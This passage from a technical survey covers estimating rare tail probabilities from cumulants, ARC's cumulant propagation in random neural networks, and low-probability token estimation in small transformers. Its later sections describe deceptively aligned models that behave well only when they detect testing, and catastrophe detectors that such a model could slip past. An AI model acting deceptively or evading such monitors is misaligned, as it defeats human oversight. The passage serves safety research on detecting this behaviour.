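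| Edgeworth | Four cumulants | 1.7×10⁻¹⁵ |
| Truncated saddlepoint | Four cumulants | 2.7×10⁻¹⁵ |
| Cornish–Fisher | Four cumulants | 3.1×10⁻¹⁵ |
| Lugannani–Rice | Whole function K(t) | 4.1×10⁻⁶ |
| Exact | | 9.8×10⁻⁷ |

The three methods that use four cumulants underestimate the probability by factors of 300 to 600 million. Their estimates roughly agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

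Their answer would be right for a different quantity. The sum of 300 independent, very slightly lopsided Laplace variables, scaled to the same variance as X, can also have the same κ₃ and κ₄, but it has only one mode and exceeds 8 with a probability of about 3×10⁻¹⁵. The probabilities of exceeding 8 for X and for this sum are both well within the sharp moment bounds, which allow any value up to 4.9×10⁻⁴.

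More cumulants help, but slowly. The average of Heₖ(Z + d) is dᵏ, so the k-th coefficient of the Gram–Charlier series around the standard normal curve is exactly εdᵏ/k!. The estimates are:

| Cumulants used | Estimate above 8 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7×10⁻¹⁵ |
| 6 | 2.1×10⁻¹³ |
| 8 | 2.1×10⁻¹¹ |
| 10 | 1.1×10⁻⁹ |
| 12 | 3.9×10⁻⁸ |
| 14 | 8.8×10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 1.3×10⁻⁵ |

With fourteen cumulants, the estimate is within 10% of the true value, but only because it happens to be passing that value as it rises. The series eventually converges because it meets Cramér's condition, but its terms keep growing until about the hundredth. Even modes that are not rare can take many moments to describe. For the Schlögl system, a chemical model with two stable states, *On Differences between Deterministic and Stochastic Models of Chemical Reactions* reports that it takes at least ten moments to describe the distribution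 accurately, especially when it has two peaks.

### When the tilted distribution has two humps

The Lugannani–Rice estimate is 4.2 times too high even though it uses the exact K(t). The saddlepoint for the threshold 8 is t = 1.446. Tilting by this amount gives a mixture of two normal distributions, one centered near 1.4 with weight 34% and one near 11.4 with weight 66%. The mixture's mean is 8, but this lies between the two peaks, where the density is low. The tilted density at 8 is 0.0007, while a normal density with the same mean and variance would be 0.082 there. Daniels's formula uses the normal value, so its estimate of the density of X at 8 is about 120 times too high.

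The usual correction hardly helps. The tilted distribution has a skewness of −0.61 and an excess kurtosis of −1.44, so the correction lowers the density estimate by only a quarter. The problem disappears beyond the second hump. For a threshold of 12, nearly all the tilted probability is in one hump, and the Lugannani–Rice estimate is only 8% too high.

This can also happen when the humps are equal. In *Asymptotic accuracy of the saddlepoint approximation for maximum likelihood estimation*, Goodman (2020) adds normal noise to a coin toss with values ±1 and looks at the density at 0. Because 0 is the mean, the saddlepoint is t = 0 and the approximation is a normal density. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the approximation gives 0.39, but the true density is 0.0005. Summing an even number of such variables creates the opposite problem, a tall, narrow peak at 0 that the approximation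 also misses. Goodman doubts that any general-purpose approximation based on moments could handle two humps well.

*Subensemble Acceptance Method 3.0* (Poberezhniuk, Kuznietsov and colleagues, 2026), which deals with particle numbers in nuclear collisions, gives a test for this kind of failure. The method uses a saddlepoint step that requires a sharp, single-peaked distribution and can become unreliable near a phase transition, where a second peak can appear. The test is whether the standardised cumulants from the third on are small. X passes easily at the third and fourth cumulants but fails at the sixth, so someone with only four cumulants would not detect the problem.

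### Sampled and derived cumulants

If the cumulants are estimated from 100,000 samples of X, there is a 90% probability that none of the samples comes from the rare mode. The samples are then standard normal and their distribution does not depend on d, so no statistic calculated from them, including the cumulants, can reveal the mode. If one sample does come from the mode, it adds about 0.1 to the estimated fourth cumulant, ten times the true value, but the largest sample alone is then enough to reveal the mode.

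Estimating K(t) directly from samples has the same limitation. Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, study the logarithm of the sample average of exp(tX). Beyond a critical t, the largest sample dominates the average, and the estimate becomes a straight line in t that gives little information about the true K(t). For normal variables, the critical value grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the sample size. By their criterion, it is about 4.3 for 100,000 samples, and ordinary error bars are valid up to half that value.

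With a rare mode, the estimate of K(t) is wrong even in the region where it looks safe. At t = 1.446, a typical sample with no points from the mode gives K(t) ≈ 1.05 with a standard error below 0.01, but the true value is 2.11. Rohwer and colleagues find that convergence is much better for bounded quantities, because a large enough sample fills the whole range. Here the sample would need several million points.

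A case from nuclear physics looks like a counterexample. *Large proton cumulants from the superposition of ordinary multiplicity distributions* (Bzdak, Koch and colleagues, 2018) tries to explain preliminary measurements of how many protons emerge from collisions of gold nuclei. It proposes that 99.67% of collisions produce about 40 protons on average and the other 0.33% about 25. The paper uses factorial cumulants, which are the derivatives of ln E[zᴺ] at z = 1 for a count N. For a Poisson distribution, all of them after the first are zero. If the two kinds of collision have means that differ by D and the rarer kind has a small probability α, the n-th factorial cumulant is about (−1)ⁿαDⁿ. This is the same pattern as εdᵏ, except that the signs alternate because the rare mode is below the main one.

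In *The QCD phase diagram and statistics friendly distributions*, Koch, Bzdak and colleagues (2020) then asked how many factorial cumulants it takes to recover the proposed distribution. A series built from four does not reproduce the small hump, one built from six comes very close, and one built from eight is almost identical to the model. They calculated that the available 150,000 collisions would determine the sixth factorial cumulant to within 18% and the eighth to within 42%. But in their model about 500 of those collisions belong to the rare mode, so the result shows that high cumulants can describe a mode that the samples already contain.

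Cumulants derived from the computation can reflect a rare event that has never been sampled. Suppose that B equals 1 when 20 fair coins all land heads, so that ε = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Anyone who knows this rule can calculate κ₃ and κ₄ without tossing a coin. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) similarly notes that its analytically calculated bounds can in principle be very sensitive to events that sampling would never detect. However, the approximation errors must be smaller than the mode's contribution, which is only 0.001 for κ₃. Even without sampling error, the problem of what to infer from the cumulants remains, because the table of estimates above 8 already assumed exact cumulants.

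### Nearer modes and bounded outputs

A rare mode closer to the main hump is harder to detect from the low-order cumulants. With d = 6 and the same ε, the mode still produces about 97% of the values above 5.5, but it adds only 0.0013 to κ₄, and its contribution first exceeds 1 at the eighth cumulant. In general, the contribution reaches 1 near order k = ln(1/ε)/ln(d), so a mode with ε = 10⁻¹² and d = 10 first shows clearly at the twelfth cumulant.

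Bounding the output makes the rare mode even harder to detect from low-order moments. Suppose an instrument saturates and reports Y = tanh(X), which always lies between −1 and 1. The event X > 8 becomes Y > tanh(8) and has the same probability. But Y has a standard deviation of 0.63, so the rare mode is now only 1.6 standard deviations from the mean. The mode changes the standardised fourth moment by less than 7×10⁻⁶ and the sixth by less than 2×10⁻⁵.

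### Splitting by mode

The simplest remedy is to treat the two modes separately. Given B, X is exactly normal, so two cumulants for each mode are enough:

P(X > 8) = (1 − ε)Q(8) + εQ(−2).

This requires knowing that the mode exists, what distinguishes it, and how probable it is. Any relative error in ε becomes the same relative error in the answer.

The law of total cumulance describes what is lost when the modes are combined. Brillinger, in *The Calculation of Cumulants via Conditioning* (1969), proved it by writing the MGF as an average of conditional MGFs and collecting powers of t. For a condition A, the third cumulant is

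κ₃(X) = E[κ₃(X|A)] + 3Cov(E[X|A], Var(X|A)) + κ₃(E[X|A]).

The law's formula for the k-th cumulant has one term for each way of dividing k objects into groups, which makes 15 terms at the fourth order, many of them equal. *On the number of segregating sites* (2017) explains that the law is attractive because a complicated distribution may become much simpler after conditioning on a second quantity. In the example, conditioning on B leaves a variance of 1 and no higher cumulants, so only the last term is nonzero, and it equals about εd³. The law gives the correct total, but the total doesn't show whether it came from one distant mode or from slight skewness everywhere. To estimate a tail probability, one should therefore keep the conditional cumulants separate and combine the probabilities at the end.

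Credit analysts split portfolios in this way. As *Saddlepoint methods in portfolio theory* (2012) explains, loans can be treated as independent once a common risk factor, such as the state of the economy, is fixed. For each value of the factor, analysts can then add the loans' CGFs and calculate a tail probability, and average these probabilities across the factor's values. They have to choose the factor beforehand, and a crisis that it does not represent stays hidden within each case.

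*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to trained neural networks that classify data. It treats the data as a mixture of classes and follows each class's cumulants from layer to layer. On handwritten digits, means and covariances accounted for most of the processing in the inner layers, while the first layer also used higher cumulants of the images. The method needs class labels in advance, and a one-in-a-million mode within a class would affect that class's cumulants as little as B affects those of X.

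### Fitting a mixture

If we know only that the distribution is a mixture of two normals of equal width, four cumulants are enough to solve for the rare one. In the example, κ₄/κ₃ gives d = 10, and κ₃/d³ then gives ε = 10⁻⁶. The resulting tail probability, 9.8×10⁻⁷, is correct.

The estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the distribution has a rare second mode. Applied to the sum of 300 Laplace variables, which has no such mode, the same calculation gives the same mode and overestimates the tail by a factor of about 300 million. The estimate can also be wrong when the mode is real. If the main hump has a skewness of −0.0005, κ₃ is halved, d comes out as 20, and the estimate is 16 times too low. Higher cumulants can test the assumption, since the sixth cumulant is 1 for the mixture and about 0.0003 for the Laplace sum. Koch and colleagues propose testing the two-mode explanation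 of the proton data in the same way.

### Tilting first, or tracking the event itself

Another remedy is to tilt the distribution until the rare mode dominates, then calculate the cumulants. Tilting X by t = 3, well past the saddlepoint, gives an almost exactly normal distribution with mean 13 and variance 1. Undoing the tilt using these two cumulants and K(3) gives an estimate of 9.8×10⁻⁷.

The difficulty is that the four-cumulant polynomial gives 4.5 for K(3), whose true value is 20.7, and this error changes the probability by a factor of about ten million. One therefore has to apply the tilt where the distribution is fully known, such as at the inputs. With the 20 coins, one could make each land heads 97% of the time, so that all 20 land heads in 54% of cases, and then correct for the known change in each coin's probabilities. But this requires knowing which inputs cause the event and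 in which direction to push them.

One can also track the event's indicator, which equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the tail probability, so a single cumulant is enough. The indicator helps when its mean can be derived from the event's causes. For the coins, this means multiplying 20 probabilities of one half. The indicator does not help if its mean has to be worked out from the first four cumulants of X, since that is the original problem.

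ARC gives a similar example, in which a detector flags an AI system's action only if the action is too large in 20 specific directions at once. If a separate feature is responsible for each direction and is active 1% of the time, multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, assuming the features are independent. If all 20 features had a common cause and were always active together, the probability would be 1%. Estimating the probability therefore requires knowing the relevant features and any important dependence between them.

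### Why a good average fit can miss the mode

ARC considers learning the relevant features automatically by fitting a flexible model to the distribution of a neural network's activations, minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model. It points out that because this divergence is an average, the fit may favour features that matter for typical behaviour over those that matter only in the tail. Its example is a "lethality" feature, which could be informative about catastrophic actions but almost useless for modelling ordinary ones.

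The incentive is small for X, because a model that ignores the rare mode completely has a divergence of only 3.5×10⁻⁵ from the truth. Misplacing the main hump by 0.008 standard deviations would produce the same divergence. Yet leaving out the mode lowers the estimated probability that X exceeds 8 by a factor of more than a billion. ARC would like a measure of fit that is more sensitive to such differences, but calls defining one a major open question.

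Cumulant propagation also needs guidance. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that tracking only the lowest-order departures from normality works for networks with random weights, but particular higher-order departures can matter much more in a trained network. ARC suspects that the method would need "advice" about which ones to track in a trained network, updated after each training step.

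## Rare outputs of random neural networks

In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, so its total is approximately normally distributed. Cumulant propagation uses this to estimate the network's average output. It can also estimate the probability of a rare output if the function in the last layer is changed.

Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights and then applies an activation function f to each result. Their default is ReLU, f(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's width is n, and its depth, L, is the number of activation layers. The weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are n independent standard normal variables. The algorithm receives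 the weights of one network, so the average is over inputs only.

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits, which combine their inputs by addition and multiplication. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) explained that ARC had reorganised its research around the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling. ARC says that pursuing this goal led to the details that made the May 2026 version of cumulant propagation accurate.

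### Two steps per layer

The matrix multiplication transforms cumulants exactly. Joint cumulants extend the covariance to three or more neurons, and if all the neurons are the same one, the joint cumulant is the ordinary cumulant. If Z = WX, the third joint cumulants are

κ(Zi, Zj, Zk) = Σ Wia Wjb Wkc κ(Xa, Xb, Xc), summed over a, b and c,

and the other orders follow the same pattern. The difficulty is the cost. At width 256, the third cumulants fill a table with almost 17 million entries, and a direct calculation of the k-th cumulants takes about n^(k+1) operations. Wu and colleagues save a factor of about n from the third order on by storing the tables in factorised form.

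The activation function requires an approximation. Let Z be the input to one neuron's activation function, with mean μ and variance σ², and let A(μ) be the average that f would have if Z were exactly normal. Then

E[f(Z)] = A(μ) + κ₃A⁽³⁾(μ)/6 + κ₄A⁽⁴⁾(μ)/24 + κ₃²A⁽⁶⁾(μ)/72 + …

Here A⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative of A with respect to μ and also the k-th coefficient of f's Hermite expansion. For ReLU, A(μ) = μQ(−μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), so the third cumulant changes the neuron's average by −κ₃μφ(μ/σ)/(6σ³). Similar but longer formulas give the joint cumulants of several neurons. The algorithm truncates these series according to a chosen highest order K.

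Truncation works because the higher cumulants of a wide random network are small. Two different neurons typically have a covariance of order 1/√n. A single neuron's third and fourth cumulants are both of order 1/n. The third is this small because the random signs of the weights cancel much of the skewness that an ordinary sum would have. The fourth cumulants therefore matter as much as the third, so the version with K = 3 also tracks one number that summarises the fourth cumulants.

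A second adjustment handles joint cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. Their series do not shrink as width increases, so any truncation leaves a large error. Wu and colleagues avoid this by also expanding powers of f. For example, they compute the variance of f(Z) from the averages of f² and f. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

### A threshold in the last layer

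To estimate a tail probability, Wu and colleagues replace the last activation function with a step function that equals 1 when Z exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability that Z exceeds 3. With z = (3 − μ)/σ, the function A(μ) is now simply Q(z), and its third derivative is φ(z)He₂(z)/σ³. Keeping only the third-cumulant term gives

P(Z > 3) ≈ Q(z) + φ(z)κ₃He₂(z)/6,

where κ₃ is now the skewness. This is the three-cumulant Gram–Charlier formula. All the earlier layers serve to supply its inputs, the mean, variance and skewness.

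The estimate therefore has the same weaknesses as that formula. At z = 5.5, the estimated probability is negative for any neuron with skewness below −0.036, and negative skewness is as common as positive when the weights are random.

The theorem on accuracy gives no guarantee here either. With K = 3, it bounds the root-mean-square error of an average output by an unknown constant times n^(−3/2). At width n = 256, n^(−3/2) is 2.4×10⁻⁴, which is far larger than the probabilities of interest. The theorem also assumes polynomial activation functions, so it does not cover step functions.

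### The tail experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers followed by the threshold at 3. They used 205 random seeds and grouped the results by true probability into seven ranges, each spanning a factor of ten. They measured relative error as the root-mean-square error in a range divided by the root-mean-square probability.

Neurons in such networks differ greatly in how often they exceed 3. In the limit of infinite width, the standard deviation of the mean across neurons is about 1.1, and each neuron's standard deviation across inputs is about 0.9. A neuron with mean 0 exceeds 3 about once in 2,700 inputs, and one with mean −2 does so about once in 100 million.

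Cumulant propagation with K = 3 used about as much computation as running N = 5,695 samples through the network. For probabilities below 1/N, or about 1.8×10⁻⁴, the methods ranked as follows, from best to worst:

| Method | Source of the cumulants | Cumulants used |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation | The weights | Mean, variance, third, and a summary of the fourth |
| Cumulant extrapolation | Samples | Mean, variance, third |
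| Gaussian extrapolation | Samples | Mean, variance |
| Always answering zero | None | None |
| Counting samples above the threshold | None | None |

At probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. Counting would need about six million samples to match that, roughly 1,100 times as many as the budget allowed. In its more cautious summary of the paper, ARC says the method "sometimes" achieves this. Cumulant propagation outperformed all the baselines until the probability fell to about 2×10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. At sufficiently small probabilities, no method was clearly better than estimating zero.

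The two extrapolation baselines help distinguish errors caused by missing cumulants from errors caused by inaccurate ones. Gaussian extrapolation performs about as well with a sampled mean and variance as with propagated ones, so most of its error must come from leaving out the third and higher cumulants. Adding a sampled third cumulant improves the estimate, and replacing it with the propagated one improves it further, so noise in the sampled value caused some of the remaining error.

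For a nearly normal neuron, the standard error of the skewness with 5,695 samples is about 0.032. At a probability of 1.8×10⁻⁶ (z ≈ 4.6), this causes an error in the Gram–Charlier estimate equal to 52% of the normal tail probability. Noise in the sampled standard deviation contributes another 21%, and noise in the sampled mean 6%. At z = 5.5, the error from the skewness alone is 90%.

The experiment does not show how much of the remaining error comes from inaccurate cumulants and how much from missing ones. Separating the two would require another baseline with nearly exact values of the first three cumulants, which a very large sample could provide. The fourth cumulant is a likely source of this error. It multiplies the normal tail by roughly exp(κ₄z⁴/24), and at z = 5.5 an excess kurtosis of only 0.026 makes this factor about 2.7. A single summary of the whole layer's fourth cumulants may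 not be accurate enough for each neuron.

### Where the method stops beating sampling

Depth is the algorithm's most serious limit. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error of an estimated average output, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. Their experiments at width 256 roughly agree, with the error growing like L^K in deep networks, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. At this width, the best versions of the algorithm outperform sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they start to do worse than sampling once K reaches 4.

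Narrow networks are also difficult, because their neurons' distributions are further from normal and the neglected terms are larger. Raising K can make the estimates worse at low width. It is unknown whether any method of this kind can match sampling when the width stays fixed and the required error shrinks towards zero, or when the depth grows without limit.

The accuracy results also apply only to random weights. The proofs cover only polynomial activation functions, but experiments with ReLU, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) gave similar results. The comparisons count arithmetic operations; in running time, ARC's unoptimised code is often slower than sampling.

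ARC hopes these limits come from the current algorithms and not from the approach. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any computation with random inputs, some method that reasons about the computation directly can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling. A stronger conjecture was that such a method could always do strictly better, by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports methods that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the stronger conjecture, but the original principle remains open.

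### Tracked cumulants at depths 16 and 32

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest to improve on these algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives one reason for the contest, which is that existing methods "break down as the depth grows". AIcrowd scores each entry by the mean squared error of its estimated averages in the last layer, multiplied by a factor that rewards using less computation. The challenge therefore tests whether propagated cumulants stay accurate over many layers, but it does not test estimates of tail probabilities.

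Phase 1 used networks of width 256 and depth 32, so L/n was 1/8. The best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. To make cumulant methods more competitive, the organisers then increased the width to 1,024 and halved the depth to 16. This reduced L/n to 1/64, as in the tail experiment. If the conjecture about depth is right, the change reduces the error bound for K = 3 by a factor of 8³ = 512.

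At depth 32, errors in the tracked cumulants increase the final error more than omitting higher cumulants does. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, tested a version of cumulant propagation that tracks only means and covariances. Its mean squared error was 1.16×10⁻⁶ when it was given the true means and covariances entering the last layer, and 6.0×10⁻⁵, about 52 times larger, when it ran from the input through all 32 layers. Henry's sampling method had an error of 1.61×10⁻⁶.

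More accurate cumulants did not always help. When Henry reset the means to their true values after every layer, the final error fell to 1.64×10⁻⁶. When he reset the covariances instead, it rose to 1.0×10⁻⁴, because errors in the covariances had been partly cancelling errors in the means. For the same reason, a correction from each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants nearly eliminated the bias in the means within a single layer, but applying it at every layer made the final estimate worse. Henry got better results by fitting corrections to the errors that build up across layers. Using 4,096 samples per network, this reduced the error to 5.9×10⁻⁶, still almost four times the error of his sampling method.

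Tracking third and fourth joint cumulants does not solve the problem at this depth. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (Henry, 2026) summarises other participants' results. One team found that the error grew with depth L as L^2.69 for K = 3 and L^4.13 for K = 4, close to the conjectured powers of 3 and 4. The team's own method keeps the third cumulants but replaces the fourth with a compressed approximation. At depth 32, its error was 77% lower than that of K = 3 and 48% lower than that of K = 4, but still about eight times the error from using a carefully spaced set of sample points.

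Another participant estimated that the challenge score, where lower is better, would be 5.5×10⁻⁸ with the true means and covariances at every layer, and 8.2×10⁻⁹ with each neuron's true skewness and kurtosis added. The best score among the published methods in the census was about 9×10⁻⁸, so even two cumulants would be competitive at depth 32 if one could compute them accurately.

At depth 16 and width 1,024, cumulants did much better. 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, describes an entry that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September 2026. The original K = 3 algorithm would have cost 3.7 times the computing budget, so this entry used a cheaper form of it. Its mean squared errors on the leaderboard's networks were:

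| Cumulants tracked | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Means and covariances | 3.93×10⁻⁶ |
| Also the third cumulants | 4.46×10⁻⁸ |
| Also an approximation to the fourth | 2.26×10⁻⁸ |

The final version was about 200 times better than pure sampling by the challenge's score. It needed the joint cumulants, because correcting only each neuron's own skewness and kurtosis left the error at 4×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁶, no better than with means and covariances alone. Setting the skewness to zero in just the last layer increased the error tenfold.

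An accurate average does not guarantee an accurate tail, because the tail formula multiplies any error in the skewness by a factor that grows with z. Henry compared third cumulants on ten networks of depth 32. Those estimated from 4,096 samples had a relative error of 3.2%, while an analytic approximation that kept contributions from only a few recent layers had an error of 43%. In the tail experiment, which used much shallower networks, the propagated third cumulants were better than the sampled ones. Sampled cumulants might therefore give better tail estimates at depth 32, at least until the analytic ones improve.

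### Which outputs allow a saddlepoint method

A saddlepoint method would avoid the polynomial correction, but for thresholds above the mean it needs an MGF that is finite for some positive t. We can infer whether a network's output has such an MGF from general facts about functions of normal variables.

For ReLU networks it does. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, and multiplying by a matrix increases distances by at most a fixed factor. The output Y is therefore Lipschitz in the input, meaning that moving the input by a distance r changes Y by at most ℓr for some constant ℓ. A standard inequality for normal inputs then gives

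E[exp(t(Y − E[Y]))] ≤ exp(ℓ²t²/2) for every t.

The MGF is finite everywhere, and every threshold above the mean has a saddlepoint if some input makes the output positive. The same argument covers GELU, and also tanh, whose outputs are bounded anyway.

The inequality proves that the MGF exists but gives a very poor estimate of it. In the tail experiment, each of the first three weight matrices can stretch a distance by a factor of about 2.83, and the last layer's weights for one neuron contribute another factor of 1.41. Multiplying these factors gives ℓ ≈ 32, while the neuron's actual standard deviation is about 0.9. The resulting upper bound on the probability that the neuron exceeds its mean by 3 is 0.996.

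Cumulant propagation does not supply the missing values of K(t) either. One could try using exp(tz) as the last activation function, since its average is the MGF. For a normal variable, that average is exp(μt + σ²t²/2), and each derivative with respect to μ multiplies it by t. With the unstandardised third cumulant, the estimate is

M(t) ≈ exp(μt + σ²t²/2) × (1 + κ₃t³/6).

To first order in κ₃, its logarithm is the truncated CGF. The calculation uses only the tracked cumulants, so it can give at most a truncated saddlepoint approximation.

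In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added in each layer), doubling the input doubles the output, so ln P(Y > s) is approximately −s²/(2a²) for large s, where a is the largest output that any input of length 1 produces. The Gram–Charlier estimate instead contains the factor exp(−s²/(2σ²)), up to a shift by the mean. Unless a equals σ, the estimate's relative error becomes severe for large enough s, even if the three cumulants are exact.

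Polynomial activation functions usually produce heavier tails. The output of such a network is a polynomial in normal variables, and its total degree D is the product of the activation functions' degrees, so three layers of quadratic functions give D = 8. If the terms of highest degree can be positive, the upper tail falls only about as fast as exp(−cs^(2/D)) for some constant c, as it does for the polynomials in the Cornish–Fisher method. The MGF is therefore finite for small t if D = 2. If D ≥ 3, it is infinite for every positive t, so thresholds above the mean have no saddlepoint.

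All the cumulants of such an output are finite, so cumulant propagation can estimate them. But even the full set of cumulants may not determine the tail, as with the cube of a normal variable. Wu and colleagues' theorems on average outputs therefore cover many networks whose tails have no saddlepoint. The ReLU networks in their tail experiment do have saddlepoints, but the theorems don't cover those networks.

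## Rare outputs of trained language models

Testing can miss harmful outputs that occur often once many people use a model. If 10,000 test queries produce no harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that answers a billion queries a day would produce 300,000 harmful outputs a day.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives two further reasons to care about such rates. Inputs may change between testing and use, especially if some users search for inputs that trigger the behaviour. A model might also be deceptively aligned, meaning that it looks for signs of being tested and behaves well only when it finds them. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave. Catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident, so ARC expects a deceptive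 model to have a far higher rate of them than a harmless one, even if both rates are tiny, and a rough estimate could then be enough to distinguish the two.

### The catastrophe detector

Estimating the rate requires a formal definition of the event. Let M be the model, D a distribution over inputs, and C a function that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The goal is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. C can itself be a language model. For the event "M writes buggy code", Wu and Hilton suggest giving the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and checking whether the answer ends in yes. If C is a neural network, C and M together form one larger network, whose average output over D is this probability.

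ARC wants a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe and that a useful model can almost always avoid triggering. Its default plan is to use a weaker but trusted model as the detector. The trusted model would get more time than the model it checks. It would question that model about each part of a proposed action, run experiments, and flag anything it did not understand.

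A detector C that catches only one catastrophe in a thousand would still be useful, because it would lower the estimated rate a thousandfold without making it zero. But if the model M can identify catastrophic actions that C can never recognise, a deceptive M will look harmless. The estimate also cannot distinguish harmless models from deceptive ones if harmless models trigger C by accident more often than deceptive models make mistakes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to strengthen the detector by checking whether an action looks harmless because it is harmless or because M selected it to look that way. However, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture.

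### An experiment on small transformers

Gabriel Wu and Hilton avoid having to build a detector by choosing a very simple event, that the model's next token is a particular token t. (Wilson Wu, who led the work on random networks, is a different person.) A token is a word or a fragment of one. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest score.

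The experiments used three transformers, the standard architecture for language models. These had one, two and four layers, and each had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, and English and Spanish words. The tokens in each input were drawn independently, so the "English" inputs were random strings of words.

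For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to estimate the true token probabilities. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or all of them in the two cases where fewer than 256 qualified. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 2³² inputs, so the estimates for the rarest targets are uncertain by about half.

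Each of the four estimation methods compared had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few to expect the most likely target to occur even once.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) uses two cumulants. For each input, it records the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The target wins when this difference is positive. GLD measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the difference and estimates the probability as

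exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c.

This is the exponential factor in the normal density when a = 1/√2 and the other constants are zero. Wu and Hilton instead fitted all four constants to the true probabilities of the target tokens.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the vector of activations from which the model computes its logits and rescales it so that its components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It then finds the shortest vector that would give the target token the highest logit. It splits each sampled vector into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it. The two parts are uncorrelated, and QLD treats them as independent. This lets it combine any sampled first part with any sampled second part, which turns 2¹⁶ samples into 2³² artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these in which the target token has the highest logit. If both parts contribute equally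 to the event, QLD needs about 1/√p samples for an event of probability p. If only one part determines whether the event occurs, it needs about 1/p, like ordinary sampling.

The other two methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and weights each input by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the token probabilities at each position separately, according to how much each token raises the target's logit on average. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) applies exponential tilting to whole inputs, multiplying each input's probability by exp(Mₜ/T), where Mₜ is the target's logit and T is an adjustable constant. It samples from the tilted distribution by a random walk that changes one token at a time.

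### Results

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Because an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, they first adjusted the estimates of QLD, ITGIS and MHIS with a fitted curve of the form axᶜ + b, leaving out the token being scored. The average losses over the eight distributions were:

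| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14-fold |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12-fold |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9-fold |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7-fold |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5-fold |

The last column gives a second measure, the mean squared error of the logarithm, as a factor. The best constant replaces ordinary sampling, which would almost always return zero.

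GLD is barely better than giving every token the same probability, and it is worse on two of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. Importance sampling does best, but its errors are still large. A loss of 1.48 would result if every estimate were about 11 times too high or four times too low. Wu and Hilton attribute MHIS's advantage on the largest model to interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores. On the four-layer model, MHIS's loss ranges from 0.55 for a pattern-completion prompt to 2.30 for strings of capitalised code words.

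The comparison is somewhat unfair to QLD in total compute, because QLD uses the same 2¹⁶ samples for all 256 targets, whereas the importance sampling methods need new ones for each target. But when Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its performance improved and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. They conclude that the limiting factor is the independence assumption. Uncorrelated parts can still have nonzero higher joint cumulants, which QLD ignores.

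The setting is also artificial. The inputs are not natural text, and a developer worried about one token could block it. A realistic catastrophe would involve a long series of tokens, or actions with effects outside the model.

### Why a normal fit to the logit difference misleads

The logit difference includes the maximum of 48,261 other logits, and the maximum of many variables is far from normally distributed. One high logit is enough to make the maximum unusually high, but it is unusually low only if all the logits are low at once.

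The accuracy of a normal fit depends on which varies more, the target's logit or the largest of the others. Suppose all 48,262 logits are independent standard normal variables. By symmetry, the target's logit is the largest with probability 1/48,262, or 2.07×10⁻⁵. The largest of the others has a mean of 4.22 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so most of the variation in the difference between the two comes from the target's logit. A normal fit to this difference gives 2.4×10⁻⁵, only 16% too high.

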